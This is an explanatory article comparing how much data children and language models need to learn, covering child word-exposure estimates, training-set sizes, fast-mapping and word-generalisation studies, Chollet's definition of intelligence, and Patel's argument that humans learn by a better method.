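# Human and machine data efficiency, and whether human learning is near a ceiling

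## What data efficiency is and how it is measured

Data efficiency, often called sample efficiency in the technical literature, is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Interest in it comes largely from comparing children with language models. By age 12 a child has heard roughly 100 million words, a figure that Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, rounded up from lower estimates. Leading open language models, which anyone can download, train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The data gap is the ratio between the data an AI system trains on and the data a person receives before reaching comparable ability, and by these figures it is 150,000 to 400,000.

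People who accept these numbers still draw very different conclusions from them because they disagree on three questions. The first is how large the gap is when humans and machines are compared on equal terms. The second is whether the gap comes from a better learning method in the brain, richer sensory experience, evolved biases encoded in the genome, or the brain's size. The third is whether people already learn about as well as any learner could, or whether human data efficiency is only a convenient benchmark that machines may one day exceed.

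Estimates of how much more data language models receive than people do vary with what is counted. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the ratio at between a thousand and a hundred thousand. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, put it close to a million. Frank compared the models of 2023 with a range of human upbringings, while Patel compared the largest recent training runs with everything a person hears and reads up to adulthood. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, treats all such ratios as order-of-magnitude illustrations, because web text is not speech to children and children also see, touch and interact. A ratio is meaningful only if we specify the unit of data, the performance both learners must reach, how often each may reuse its data, and what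 each already knows.

### How a language model learns

Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. Developers collect text, cut it into tokens and feed it to a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes the loss, a measure of prediction error equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the process over the whole training set. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, used 15.5 trillion tokens for the model it describes in *Kimi K2* (2025). Its competitor DeepSeek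 used 33 trillion for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The result is a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions or finish tasks. Developers train it further on smaller sets of worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. DeepSeek did this separately for mathematics, coding and other domains, then trained a single model to imitate the resulting specialist models. These later stages can use far less data than the earlier ones. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, another 3.2 trillion in a middle phase, and 37.5 billion after that, about a third of one per cent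 of the earlier total.

Data is hard to count in reinforcement learning, though. A student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times, as Patel points out. A thousand attempts at one problem could count as a thousand pieces of data or as one. The choice is partly a matter of convention, and it greatly changes the ratio of machine to human data.

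After training, a model's parameters usually stay fixed, but it can still learn a task from material in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. A frontier model will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after a single worked example. The same system can therefore look very inefficient or very efficient with data, depending on whether one counts the trillions of tokens used to train it or only the example in the prompt.

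### Unit, threshold and reuse

Word and token counts are close enough that substituting one for the other causes little error. Token counts include punctuation and fragments of words, so in English they are typically about a third higher than word counts. The amount of text needed to express the same content also varies by language. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, correct for this. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) treats 105 megabytes of Dutch as equal to 100 megabytes of English.

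Other changes of unit matter much more. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* estimates both a child's data and a model's in bits. If the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second, a 12-year-old has received 2.4 quadrillion bits through vision alone over 200 million waking seconds. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, holds 160 trillion bits, so by this measure the child has received 15 times as much data as the model. Counting the bits needed to store the text, instead of the information in it, reduces the factor to 4. Neither count measures how much of the visual information helps anyone learn to talk.

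The performance threshold matters because learners improve at different rates. Suppose two learners have errors of $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1/4}$ after $n$ examples. To reach an error of 0.1, the first needs 100 examples and the second needs 10,000, which is 100 times as many. To reach 0.01, the first needs 10,000 and the second needs 100 million, which is 10,000 times as many. How much more efficient the first learner is therefore depends on the error level at which they are compared.

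Machine-learning researchers measure data efficiency by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much data different methods need to reach it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens and estimated that a standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the loss of their best method. When they applied related techniques to further training on mathematical text, the amount of data needed fell by a factor of 17.5.

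It is harder to hold the level of performance fixed when comparing people with machines, because the tests differ. Frank observes that children usually get simple tasks with plenty of help from the experimenter, while models get complex reasoning problems. The choice of test can also determine whether there is a gap at all. Warstadt and colleagues found that the winning entries in the BabyLM contest, trained on at most 100 million words, outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the contest's own language tests. But a schoolchild can learn a new board game from an explanation, and models trained on so little text mostly fail to pick up new tasks this way. Gul and colleagues still list in-context learning at this scale as an open problem.

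Then there is reuse. Someone who reads a thousand-word article ten times has read one article and ten thousand words, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) puts it. The usual notation, found for example in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), keeps the two quantities apart:

$$D = U N_E$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $N_E$ is the number of passes over them (epochs), and $D$ is the total number of tokens the model processes. A claim that a model learned from 100 million words normally refers to $U$, and $D$ may be many times larger.

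*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 result that training a model on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training it on fresh text, after which the benefit of repetition fades quickly. Kim and colleagues found that with ordinary settings, too many passes over the text make a model worse, because it starts to fit chance patterns in its training text that do not hold elsewhere. With much stronger penalties on large parameter values, the best results came at 8 to 16 passes.

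It is less clear how much repetition a fair comparison with children should allow, and the BabyLM organisers have changed their minds about it. At first they let contestants repeat the data freely, noting evidence that people replay some experiences in memory. They later judged it developmentally implausible to see every sentence hundreds of times, and they now cap total exposure in the 100-million-word track at a billion words, or about ten passes through the data.

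### Priors and inductive bias

Data efficiency also depends on what each learner already knew. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but has already spent about 16 years seeing, moving and watching traffic. What the teenager learned in those years is part of their prior, which is whatever a learner brings to a task, inherited or learned earlier.

A small example shows how much a prior can matter. Ana and Ben watch someone draw 2, 8 and 4 at random from a hidden set of whole numbers up to 100. The set could be the fifty even numbers or the six powers of two from 2 to 64. Before the draws, Ana thinks the two sets are equally likely. Ben has seen many lists of even numbers, so he thinks the even numbers are ten thousand times more likely.

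Each of these draws had a 1 in 50 chance under the even-number rule and a 1 in 6 chance under the powers-of-two rule, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of powers of two by 50/6, or about 8.3. Three draws multiply them by about 579. Ana now favours powers of two by 579 to 1 and would be astonished to see a 10, while Ben still favours even numbers by 17 to 1 and would not be surprised by one. Two more draws, say 64 and 16, would lead Ben to favour powers of two by 4 to 1.

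In Bayesian terms, the odds Ana and Ben each started from are their priors. If the rule is powers of two, Ana is the more data-efficient learner, although she and Ben do the same calculation. If the rule is even numbers and the early draws were powers of two by coincidence, Ben was right from the start, and Ana is confidently wrong until a number like 10 is drawn.

Inductive bias is the more general term for whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others before it has enough data to choose between them. It need not be expressed as explicit odds. A program that can only draw straight lines will fit a straight line to any three points, and a neural network's structure and training method make it favour some patterns over others. Every learner needs such a bias. The No Free Lunch theorem states that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible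 problem, so one can beat another only on a narrower range of problems that suit its assumptions.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising on those tasks. By this definition, if two systems have similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

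Chollet argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by coding in knowledge or by supplying unlimited data. He illustrates this with a lookup table that stores an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with a good response. In any new situation, the table plays the response stored for the most similar one. With enough entries it would play superbly, but it could do nothing else. He saw something similar in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of the public being able to play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to win.

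A fair test then has to equalise priors, but it is difficult to decide which ones. Chollet wants to equalise knowledge about the world, such as the expectation that objects persist or that agents pursue goals. He would not equalise inherited learning strategies, because on his account they are the intelligence a test is meant to measure. So if evolution gave infants knowledge of objects, a fair comparison should give the machine the same knowledge, but if it also gave them a better way of learning, that advantage should count towards their score. Chollet concedes that the boundary is fluid, because the brain's machinery for navigation could count as either knowledge or a learning strategy.

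He offers the definition as a practical tool and acknowledges that others may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence, but questions whether intelligence is nothing more than that and asks what "efficiency" means.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has turned the definition into a score. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player meets an unfamiliar game on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions and no stated goal. The foundation counts the actions a system needs and compares that number with the number people needed on their first encounter. It acknowledges that learning uses several resources, including data, time, computation and risk, but deliberately uses the number of actions as a single measure of them all. Reasoning between moves does not add to the count. In March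 2026, frontier systems scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that that model's successor scored 100% in December, though only with a special test set-up.

### Computation and energy

The September result cost $26,000 to produce, which the score does not reflect. Data efficiency is about how many examples or interactions a learner needs, whereas computational efficiency is about how many arithmetic operations it performs. A learner can often use less data by doing more computation, and vice versa. For example, Kim and colleagues estimated a fivefold reduction in the data needed, but their best method trains several large models separately, each on many passes through the same text, and averages their predictions. This takes far more arithmetic than training one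 model on a single pass.

While new text was easy to get, developers had little reason to use extra computation to learn more from less of it. Some of today's data gap between humans and models therefore reflects that lack of incentive rather than the limits of current methods. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining computation grows fourfold, so the incentive should get stronger over time.

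Energy use is a separate measure from data and computation because it depends on the hardware. The same training run can use less electricity on newer chips, with no change in the data or the number of operations. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or about 2,100 kilowatt-hours over 12 years. It uses little energy but may still do a great deal of computation. Gul and colleagues put no limit on computation in the BabyLM contest, partly because, by some estimates, the entries are unlikely to use more than a child's brain does.

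## How many words and examples children need

Nobody has recorded every word a child hears growing up, so researchers estimate the total by recording part of a child's day, counting the words and multiplying by waking hours. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used transcripts of 42 children, to whom adults spoke about 1,537 words an hour. Over 12 waking hours a day, this comes to 561,000 words a month, or about 20 million by the third birthday. If a word lasts 0.4 seconds, as *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) assumes, 1,537 words take about ten minutes to say, so no adult is talking to the child for most of an average hour.

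The number of words children hear varies widely between families. Frank gives 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with a rough ceiling of 30 to 40 million by age three. Other estimates are similar. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) gives 10 to 33 million words by age three, and *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives 13,000 words a day, or 19 million over the first four years. For age five, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (2026) lists three published ranges, which together span 6 to 60 million words.

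This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the figures come from the same two sets of American recordings, one published by Betty Hart and Todd Risley in the 1990s and the other by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues in 2017. Word counts can also be estimated from the number of sentences. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025) estimates that a child encounters 10 million utterances by age five. At about 4.5 words each, the average for sentences in transcripts of children's conversations, that would be 45 million words, towards the top of the range.

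For older children, the usual figure of 100 million words is high. Warstadt and colleagues started from 2 to 7 million words a year, which gives 24 to 84 million by age 12. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) gives two estimates for the first 18 years: 32 million words for a child who hears 600 words an hour for 8 hours a day, and 142 million for one who hears 1,800 an hour for 12 hours a day. Frank (2023) estimates that reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year, and that someone who reads this much may reach 400 million by age 20. He estimates that a 20-year-old who grew up hearing little speech and did not read has received about 30 million.

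### Communities that rarely talk to small children

Most of these figures describe North American families, where adults talk to babies a lot. In *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019) observed daily life among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia and found that people spent less than one minute per daylight hour talking to a child under four. That is roughly a tenth of the time American mothers spend talking to their babies, according to Scientific American. At 150 words a minute and 12 daylight hours a day, a Tsimane child would hear less than 2 million words addressed to them by age three.

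Tseltal Mayan children in Mexico hear about 3.6 minutes of speech addressed to them per hour, around a third of the North American estimate. They still begin to say single words and combine them at the usual ages, according to *Early language experience in a Papuan community*. The share of speech that adults address to the child differs almost tenfold between children in Chicago and Yucatec Mayan children under three, according to figures cited in *Cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences*.

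All these children also overhear other people's conversations. Cristia and colleagues found that the people around a Tsimane child received about four times as much talk as the child did. If toddlers learn much from overheard speech, their useful input is several times larger than the speech directed at them. But overheard words are often harder to learn from, because the child may not see what the speakers are talking about.

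The Tseltal result matters for data efficiency because the amount of speech a child receives is only an upper limit on the amount the child needs. If Tseltal children reach the same milestones with a third of the directed speech, a typical North American toddler may be hearing more than those milestones require. These are early milestones, though, and are weak evidence of how many words a child will know at five.

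Children who hear more adult speech also vocalise more. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings of children's daily lives. Medical Xpress' *Study analyzes what babies hear, say on six continents* (2023) reports that the children produced 27 more vocalisations for every 100 adult vocalisations an hour. The researchers found no link with the mother's education. Causation could run in either direction, since a talkative child gives adults more to reply to.

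### The ratio to current training sets

Children's input has stayed about the same while language models' training sets have grown enormously. Google trained its 2018 model BERT on about 3.3 billion words, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion in 2022, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023). According to a 2023 leak, another model was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Many companies keep these numbers secret, so the newest public figures come mostly from developers of open models. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, among the highest figures any developer has disclosed.

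At about three words to every four tokens, 33 trillion tokens are roughly 25 trillion words. Dividing by the human estimates gives these ratios:

| Person | Words heard or read | Training words per human word |
|---|---|---|
| Age 3, average American input | 20 million | 1.25 million |
| Age 5, little speech | 6 million | 4.2 million |
| Age 5, a lot of speech | 60 million | 420,000 |
| Age 12, BabyLM figure | 100 million | 250,000 |
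| Age 20, little speech and no reading | 30 million | 830,000 |
| Age 20, heavy reader | 400 million | 63,000 |

The ratio varies by a factor of almost 70 depending on the person. Frank's 2023 range was lower, mainly because he used training sets of 0.5 to 3.6 trillion tokens.

These ratios do not measure how much text a model needs to match a child. BERT's training set was only 33 times as large as a 12-year-old's input, while DeepSeek's is 250,000 times as large. The ratio grew between 2018 and 2026 because developers trained models on more text, not because children became more efficient. The newer models also know far more than any 12-year-old, so the gap at a child's level of ability could be much smaller than the table suggests. Measuring that gap requires models trained on child-scale data.

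### Learning a word from one exposure

We also can't tell from a total word count how often a child must hear a particular word to learn it. Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, tested what three-year-olds pick up from a single casual encounter. They used "chromium" as a name for olive green. A nursery teacher might ask a child to fetch the chromium tray, not the red one, so that the child could choose the right tray without paying attention to the new word. About a week later, a different adult tested the child in another room.

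About half of the 19 children had learned something. Some, for example, knew that chromium was a colour but not which one. Carey and Bartlett called this quick, partial learning fast mapping. When they asked the children to find the chromium colour among nine colours, eight children chose olive. Guessing could explain this result, because 30% of a comparison group who had never heard the word also chose olive. Ten weeks later the children heard the word twice more from their teachers, but only one child learned its full meaning.

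Later accounts often overstated the result. Swingley, a psychologist who studies early word learning, points out that fewer than one in ten of the children seemed to have linked the word to olive green.

Carey and Bartlett compared their result with a dissertation in which Rice taught colour words to 11 children of about the same age who knew none. The children needed 85 trials on average to learn to answer "red" and 52 to learn "green". Seven children then needed an average of 430 trials to learn to tell red from green, and the other four had not learned after 1,000. In the chromium experiment, by contrast, children who knew only a few colour words did as well as those who knew nine or more. The first colour words may take so many trials because the child must also work out what sort of property a colour word describes. Once the child knows that, they need far less evidence to learn another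 colour word.

Children also forget most of what they fast-map. Horst and Samuelson, in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants* (2008), showed two-year-olds familiar and unfamiliar objects and asked for one by a new name. The children were very good at choosing the right object but remembered very few of the names five minutes later. They retained the first four names if the experimenter also named the objects directly.

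Children can remember a word for much longer under better conditions. *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds* (Spiegel and Halberda, 2011) describes a study in which children still remembered a single new word a month after first encountering it. *Remembering New Words* reports an experiment in which an adult shook an object, said its name several times and had three-year-olds repeat it. Just over 60% remembered the word a month later, compared with around 10% without this help. Researchers may therefore count several repetitions and a lot of teaching as one example.

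Even when infants remember a word, they may not know what else it applies to. Ten-month-olds in *The Limits of Infants' Early Word Learning* learned names for two objects from minimal exposure. They mostly failed to extend the names to new objects of the same kind, although there was weak evidence that they could when the two objects were very different.

### Generalising from three examples

By age three or four, children can extend a word sensibly from very few examples. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) explain this with the same kind of calculation that led Ana to powers of two. Suppose someone shows a child a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If the speaker picks examples at random from the word's true meaning, the probability of seeing a particular set of $n$ examples $X$ under a hypothesis $h$ is:

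$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^n$$

Here $\text{size}(h)$ is the number of things the word would cover if it meant $h$, and the formula applies only if $h$ covers all the examples. If there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians, one Dalmatian example favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1, and three favour it by 1,000 to 1, because it would be a suspicious coincidence for three random dogs all to be Dalmatians.

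The prior matters just as much. A learner that gave every possible set of objects the same prior probability would conclude that "fep" meant exactly the three animals it had seen, because that set makes those examples most probable, and it could never apply the word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum assume that people consider only a few nested natural categories and favour the more distinctive ones.

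To test the idea, they taught 22 adults invented words for animals, vegetables and vehicles. Adults extended a word to the wider category (all dogs, say) 76% of the time after one example, but only 16% of the time after three examples of the same narrow kind. Three- and four-year-olds showed the same shift, from 40% to 6%. Children who saw one object heard it named three times, so they heard the word as often as children who saw three objects. Children also learned broad meanings when the three examples were as different as a dog, a toucan and a pig. They then extended the word to other members of the broad category 62% of the time, compared with 17% after a single example.

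Researchers dispute whether children do anything like this calculation. Spencer, Perone and colleagues attribute the effect to general processes of attention, memory and visual comparison. *Word learning as category formation* notes that the Bayesian model compares a large set of hypotheses against all the examples so far, which would be demanding for a toddler.

On either account, three examples are enough only because the child already has categories like these. A four-year-old who learns "fep" from three dogs has seen dogs many times before. The experiment measures how many examples a child needs to attach a word to a familiar category, and learning the category itself may take far more.

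Some of the useful assumptions are probably learned too. After one example, adults extended a word to the wider category almost twice as often as children did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned that people usually call a Dalmatian a dog.

The shape bias is a better-known case. During their first two years, children start to extend the name of a new object to other things of the same shape, according to the review of earlier work in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023). A child could learn this bias from a small vocabulary, because early words such as "cup", "ball" and "spoon" mostly apply to things with a characteristic shape. In 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues described learning object names as "on-the-job training for attention". A child with this bias who hears the name of a blue plastic whisk can ignore the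 colour and the plastic, and so learn a lot from one example about which other objects share the name.

### Why later words need fewer exposures

If children learn how to learn words, each new word should take less exposure than the last. Frank's 2026 study measures how fast this happens, using checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. Its five datasets cover 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, with at least three checklists per child. Three datasets are in American English, one is in Norwegian and one is in Japanese.

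His model treats each word as a bucket and each time the child hears it as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child has learned the word. The probability that child $i$ says word $j$ depends on the child's ability $\theta_i$ and the word's difficulty $\delta_j$:

$$P(w_{i,j}=1) = \frac{e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}}{1+e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}}$$

The child's ability grows with age $t$:

$$\theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log(t/a_0) + \log H$$

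Here $\xi_i$ is the child's baseline efficiency, $a_0$ is a reference age of 18 months, and $H$ is a constant for waking hours. The important term is the exponent $\kappa_i$. Together, the two formulas imply that the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to $t^{\kappa_i}$. If $\kappa_i$ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to age. Children hear about the same number of words every month, so the odds also grow in proportion to the total number of words heard, and each drop counts equally. If $\kappa_i$ is above 1, later drops count for more.

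Frank estimates an average exponent of 10.6 to 13.3, depending on the dataset. If about 5% of children say a word at 18 months, the odds are roughly 1 to 21. By 24 months, the children are a third older. With an exponent of 10.6, the odds increase by a factor of $(4/3)^{10.6}$, or about 21, so half of the children now say the word. With an exponent of 1, only 6% would say it at 24 months, and the share would not reach half until they were over 31 years old.

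The model without acceleration fits all five datasets far worse. It puts the ages at which children learn the checklist words between 5 months and 21 years, while the accelerating model puts them between 14 and 35 months. Frank also used earlier checklists from 371 Norwegian children to predict a later one for each child. Allowing acceleration improved the prediction for 84% of the children when he used two earlier checklists, and for 92% when he used five. Measuring how much a particular child accelerates is harder, because most families filled in too few checklists.

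Multiplying the number of words a child hears per month by the age in months at which half of children say a particular word, and then by that word's share of speech, gives the number of times a child has heard it by that age. Children have heard a word about 7,900 times if it makes up one in every thousand words and they first say it at 14 months, but only about 20 times if it makes up one in a million and they first say it at 35 months. Frank gives the example of a toddler who hears "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a preschooler who hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeats it the next day.

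Words learned later are also rarer, so children would have heard them fewer times by the time they learned them, even if children never got better at learning. When Frank repeated the calculation without acceleration, the decline was much shallower, with a slope about a seventh as steep for nouns. But he calculated exposures from average word frequencies and did not count what each child heard. The children in his data are also younger than the preschooler at the zoo.

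Language models showed no such acceleration. Frank trained small models with 124 million parameters on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how each model's predictions of individual words improved during training and found exponents around 1. Because this training repeated the same text, he also trained 180 separate models on amounts ranging from 0.5 to 24 million words, as if each were a child of a different age. These showed no acceleration either. When he applied the same word-by-word method to the children's data, the exponents were still far higher than the models'.

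The scaling law for these models shows the same contrast. Their average loss $L$ on the checklist words, after training on $D$ words, was close to:

$$L(D) = E + B D^{-\beta}$$

$E$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove, $B$ is a constant, and $\beta$ was about 0.32. The second term is the loss that more data can remove. Doubling the data multiplies this term by $2^{-0.32}$, or about 0.8, so each doubling removes about 20% of it, whether from 1 to 2 million words or from 10 to 20 million. On Frank's equivalent measure for children, the proportion rises as they get older.

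This may explain part of the data gap, but the study cannot establish the cause. Age and experience increase together, so a rising curve could reflect what children have learned or how their brains have matured. Memory and the speed at which children process speech both improve greatly in the first three years. Children also use words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. But Frank notes that in an earlier model by Mitchell and McMurray, letting known words help with new ones changed the timing of vocabulary growth but could not by itself make it accelerate. He thinks simpler input at younger ages is an unlikely cause, because parents do not usually adjust their language closely to a child's level, and ordering text from easy to hard does not improve language models.

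The measurements have limits as well. Parents report what a child says, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking words they already understood. Frank scores the models on how well they predict words in text, which involves no speech. His result also covers only gradual learning in small models trained from scratch, not in-context learning in large ones, which is much closer to the example of the preschooler and the ibex.

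### Images and objects

People also seem to need less visual data than machines, although the measured gap is much smaller than for language. Huber and colleagues showed 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults photographs for 0.3 seconds each, and asked them to choose from 16 categories such as bear, clock and chair. Many of the photographs had added noise or other distortions. The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, did worse than adults on undistorted photographs, mainly because of a few categories. For example, they recognised 36% of the clocks, while adults recognised 97%. Distortion reduced the accuracy of these children and the adults by about the same proportion.

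To estimate how many images a person has seen, the researchers counted fixations, the periods, typically about a third of a second, when the eyes rest on one point. By this count, the 13- to 15-year-olds had seen about 779 million images. The only model with similar accuracy on distorted pictures had processed 7.2 billion, about nine times as many, in two passes over 3.6 billion images. Two older models had processed about as many images as the 4- to 6-year-olds by the more generous counts, but were 15 to 30% less robust to distortion.

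This method may overstate how much a child has seen, because successive fixations often show almost the same scene. Counting one image per second instead gives a 14-year-old roughly 240 million images and raises the ratio to about 30. Huber and colleagues also tried one image every eight seconds and one every minute. On one of the middle estimates, the gap disappeared for a model called BiT-M. It was trained on 14 million distinct images, about as many as a 6- or 7-year-old has seen, and recognized distorted images about as well as a child that age, although it went over its training images many times.

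The number of different objects a child sees may be more informative than the number of images. Head-mounted cameras show that toddlers see only a few objects from any one category, but see those few very often and from many angles. A child may learn what a cup is from thousands of views of perhaps five cups. An image dataset usually contains many cups photographed once each, so it isn't clear whether the child or a model trained on the dataset has more data.

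The models that matched people's accuracy also relied on different features than people did. Huber and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 88 to 97% of the time, with no clear change from age 4 to adulthood. Even the models with the largest training sets relied more on texture. The models may therefore need so many images partly because of the features they learn to use. If so, a model that relied on shape might need fewer.

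## The view that people learn by a better method

Some people conclude from the data gap that the brain uses a better learning method than any AI system has today. Patel sets out the case in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which he published in June 2026. His argument rests on five premises:

1. By adulthood a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens of language, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.
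2. Evolution does not make up the difference, because the genome is far too small to store a trained model's parameters.
3. Sensory experience does not make it up either. People who are blind or deaf receive much less of it and are just as intelligent.
4. Larger models would not close the gap, because under a published scaling law even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold.
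5. Even after pretraining, a model needs a great deal of data for each new skill, and an educated adult does not.

He concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

Most of this is an argument by elimination. If genes, senses and size cannot explain the gap, the remaining explanation is the way people learn. The claim about new skills is different. It could hold even if evolution had given people the equivalent of pretraining, because a pretrained model does not start from nothing either.

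Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, which is true only towards the upper end of his range for training data. He assumes 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million over 18 years at 15 waking hours a day. Ten trillion training tokens would be 50,000 times as much, and 100 trillion would be 500,000 times. A million-fold gap would require 200 trillion tokens, which is within his range but five times the 40 trillion at the top of the range for leading open models. Also counting everything a person sees, hears and feels, which Patel puts at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, lowers the ratio to between 100 and 10,000. All these ratios are well above ten, so his point about larger models doesn't depend on the exact number.

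### What one more skill costs

An experienced programmer can learn another language from its manual and some practice. Patel says a pretrained model, by contrast, needs at least hundreds of experts for each skill. He cites job listings from Mercor and Surge, companies that recruit specialists to produce training data. They seek people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write securities filings and consultants to write market research. The experts write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking criteria. The industry earns billions of dollars a year.

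This is partly because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already gets right some of the time. If a model solves a task once in 100,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts have only a 1% chance of including a success to learn from. If expert examples first raise the success rate to 1 in 100, 1,000 attempts will include about ten successes.

Long tasks make learning even slower, because the model may write many thousands of tokens before it receives a score. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that on the longest chains of reasoning, a model gains less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. But those few bits may be unusually valuable. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that they help the model succeed at the task itself, whereas the far more numerous bits from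 pretraining mostly help it predict text.

Patel's evidence about new skills is indirect. Job listings and revenue show how much data companies buy from experts, which may be much more than a model needs to match a competent beginner. Someone who has spent a month on a new programming language can do useful work but is no expert, whereas a company that sells a model to law firms wants expert work every time. A fair test would be to count how many examples a pretrained model needs to reach the level the programmer reached in that month.

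He also argues that data drives most AI progress. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months, and he reasons that catching up would take longer if methods mattered most, because competitors can train on the outputs of a rival's model but can't see its developers' training methods. However, some leading developers publish their methods, which also helps competitors catch up.

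### Learning from the prompt

The main reply to Patel is that he compares adult learning with the wrong kind of machine learning. A programmer reading the manual for a new language is more like a model with that manual in its prompt than like a model in training. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), an online discussion of the essay, one commenter says models can already learn new programming languages this way, from a few samples or even one. A reader commenting on Dwarkesh, Patel's site, suggests models may be much more data-efficient than people at learning a language from a prompt.

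Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had made a similar point in a February 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei*). He agreed that the difference in training data is real and puzzling, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. In his view, pretraining is between evolution and a person's lifetime learning, and in-context learning is between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If so, we should not expect pretraining to be as data-efficient as adult learning.

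Patel asked why, in that case, companies build so many training environments to teach models particular tools, such as the messaging program Slack. Amodei answered that the aim is to train models on a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other text, but its successor, which learned from a wide range of web pages, did. It could continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out the relation between them, although it had not been trained on the task in that form. Amodei expects varied tasks to improve generalisation in reinforcement learning in the same way.

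If he is right, each new skill should need less specialised data than the last. Rising spending on expert data does not show whether this is happening, because companies could be spending more on each skill or teaching many more skills.

The reply also leaves open how a model could keep improving at a job for months. A model starts each new conversation without what it learned from earlier prompts, unless someone supplies it again. Amodei himself described in-context learning as a little weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job. He estimated that a million tokens, a large prompt by the standards of early 2026, might hold days or weeks of human reading.

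Patel gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He said language models might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee. Amodei pointed to programming, where a model can read a company's code and pick up in one session what might take a new engineer six months. Patel replied that code is an unusually complete written record of the work, and few other jobs have one. In-context learning therefore resembles how an adult learns from a manual more than how one learns a job that nobody has written down.

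It also does not explain why a model needs trillions of tokens before it can learn quickly from a prompt, when a person acquires a similar ability from a tiny fraction of that text.

### Evidence for a different learning algorithm

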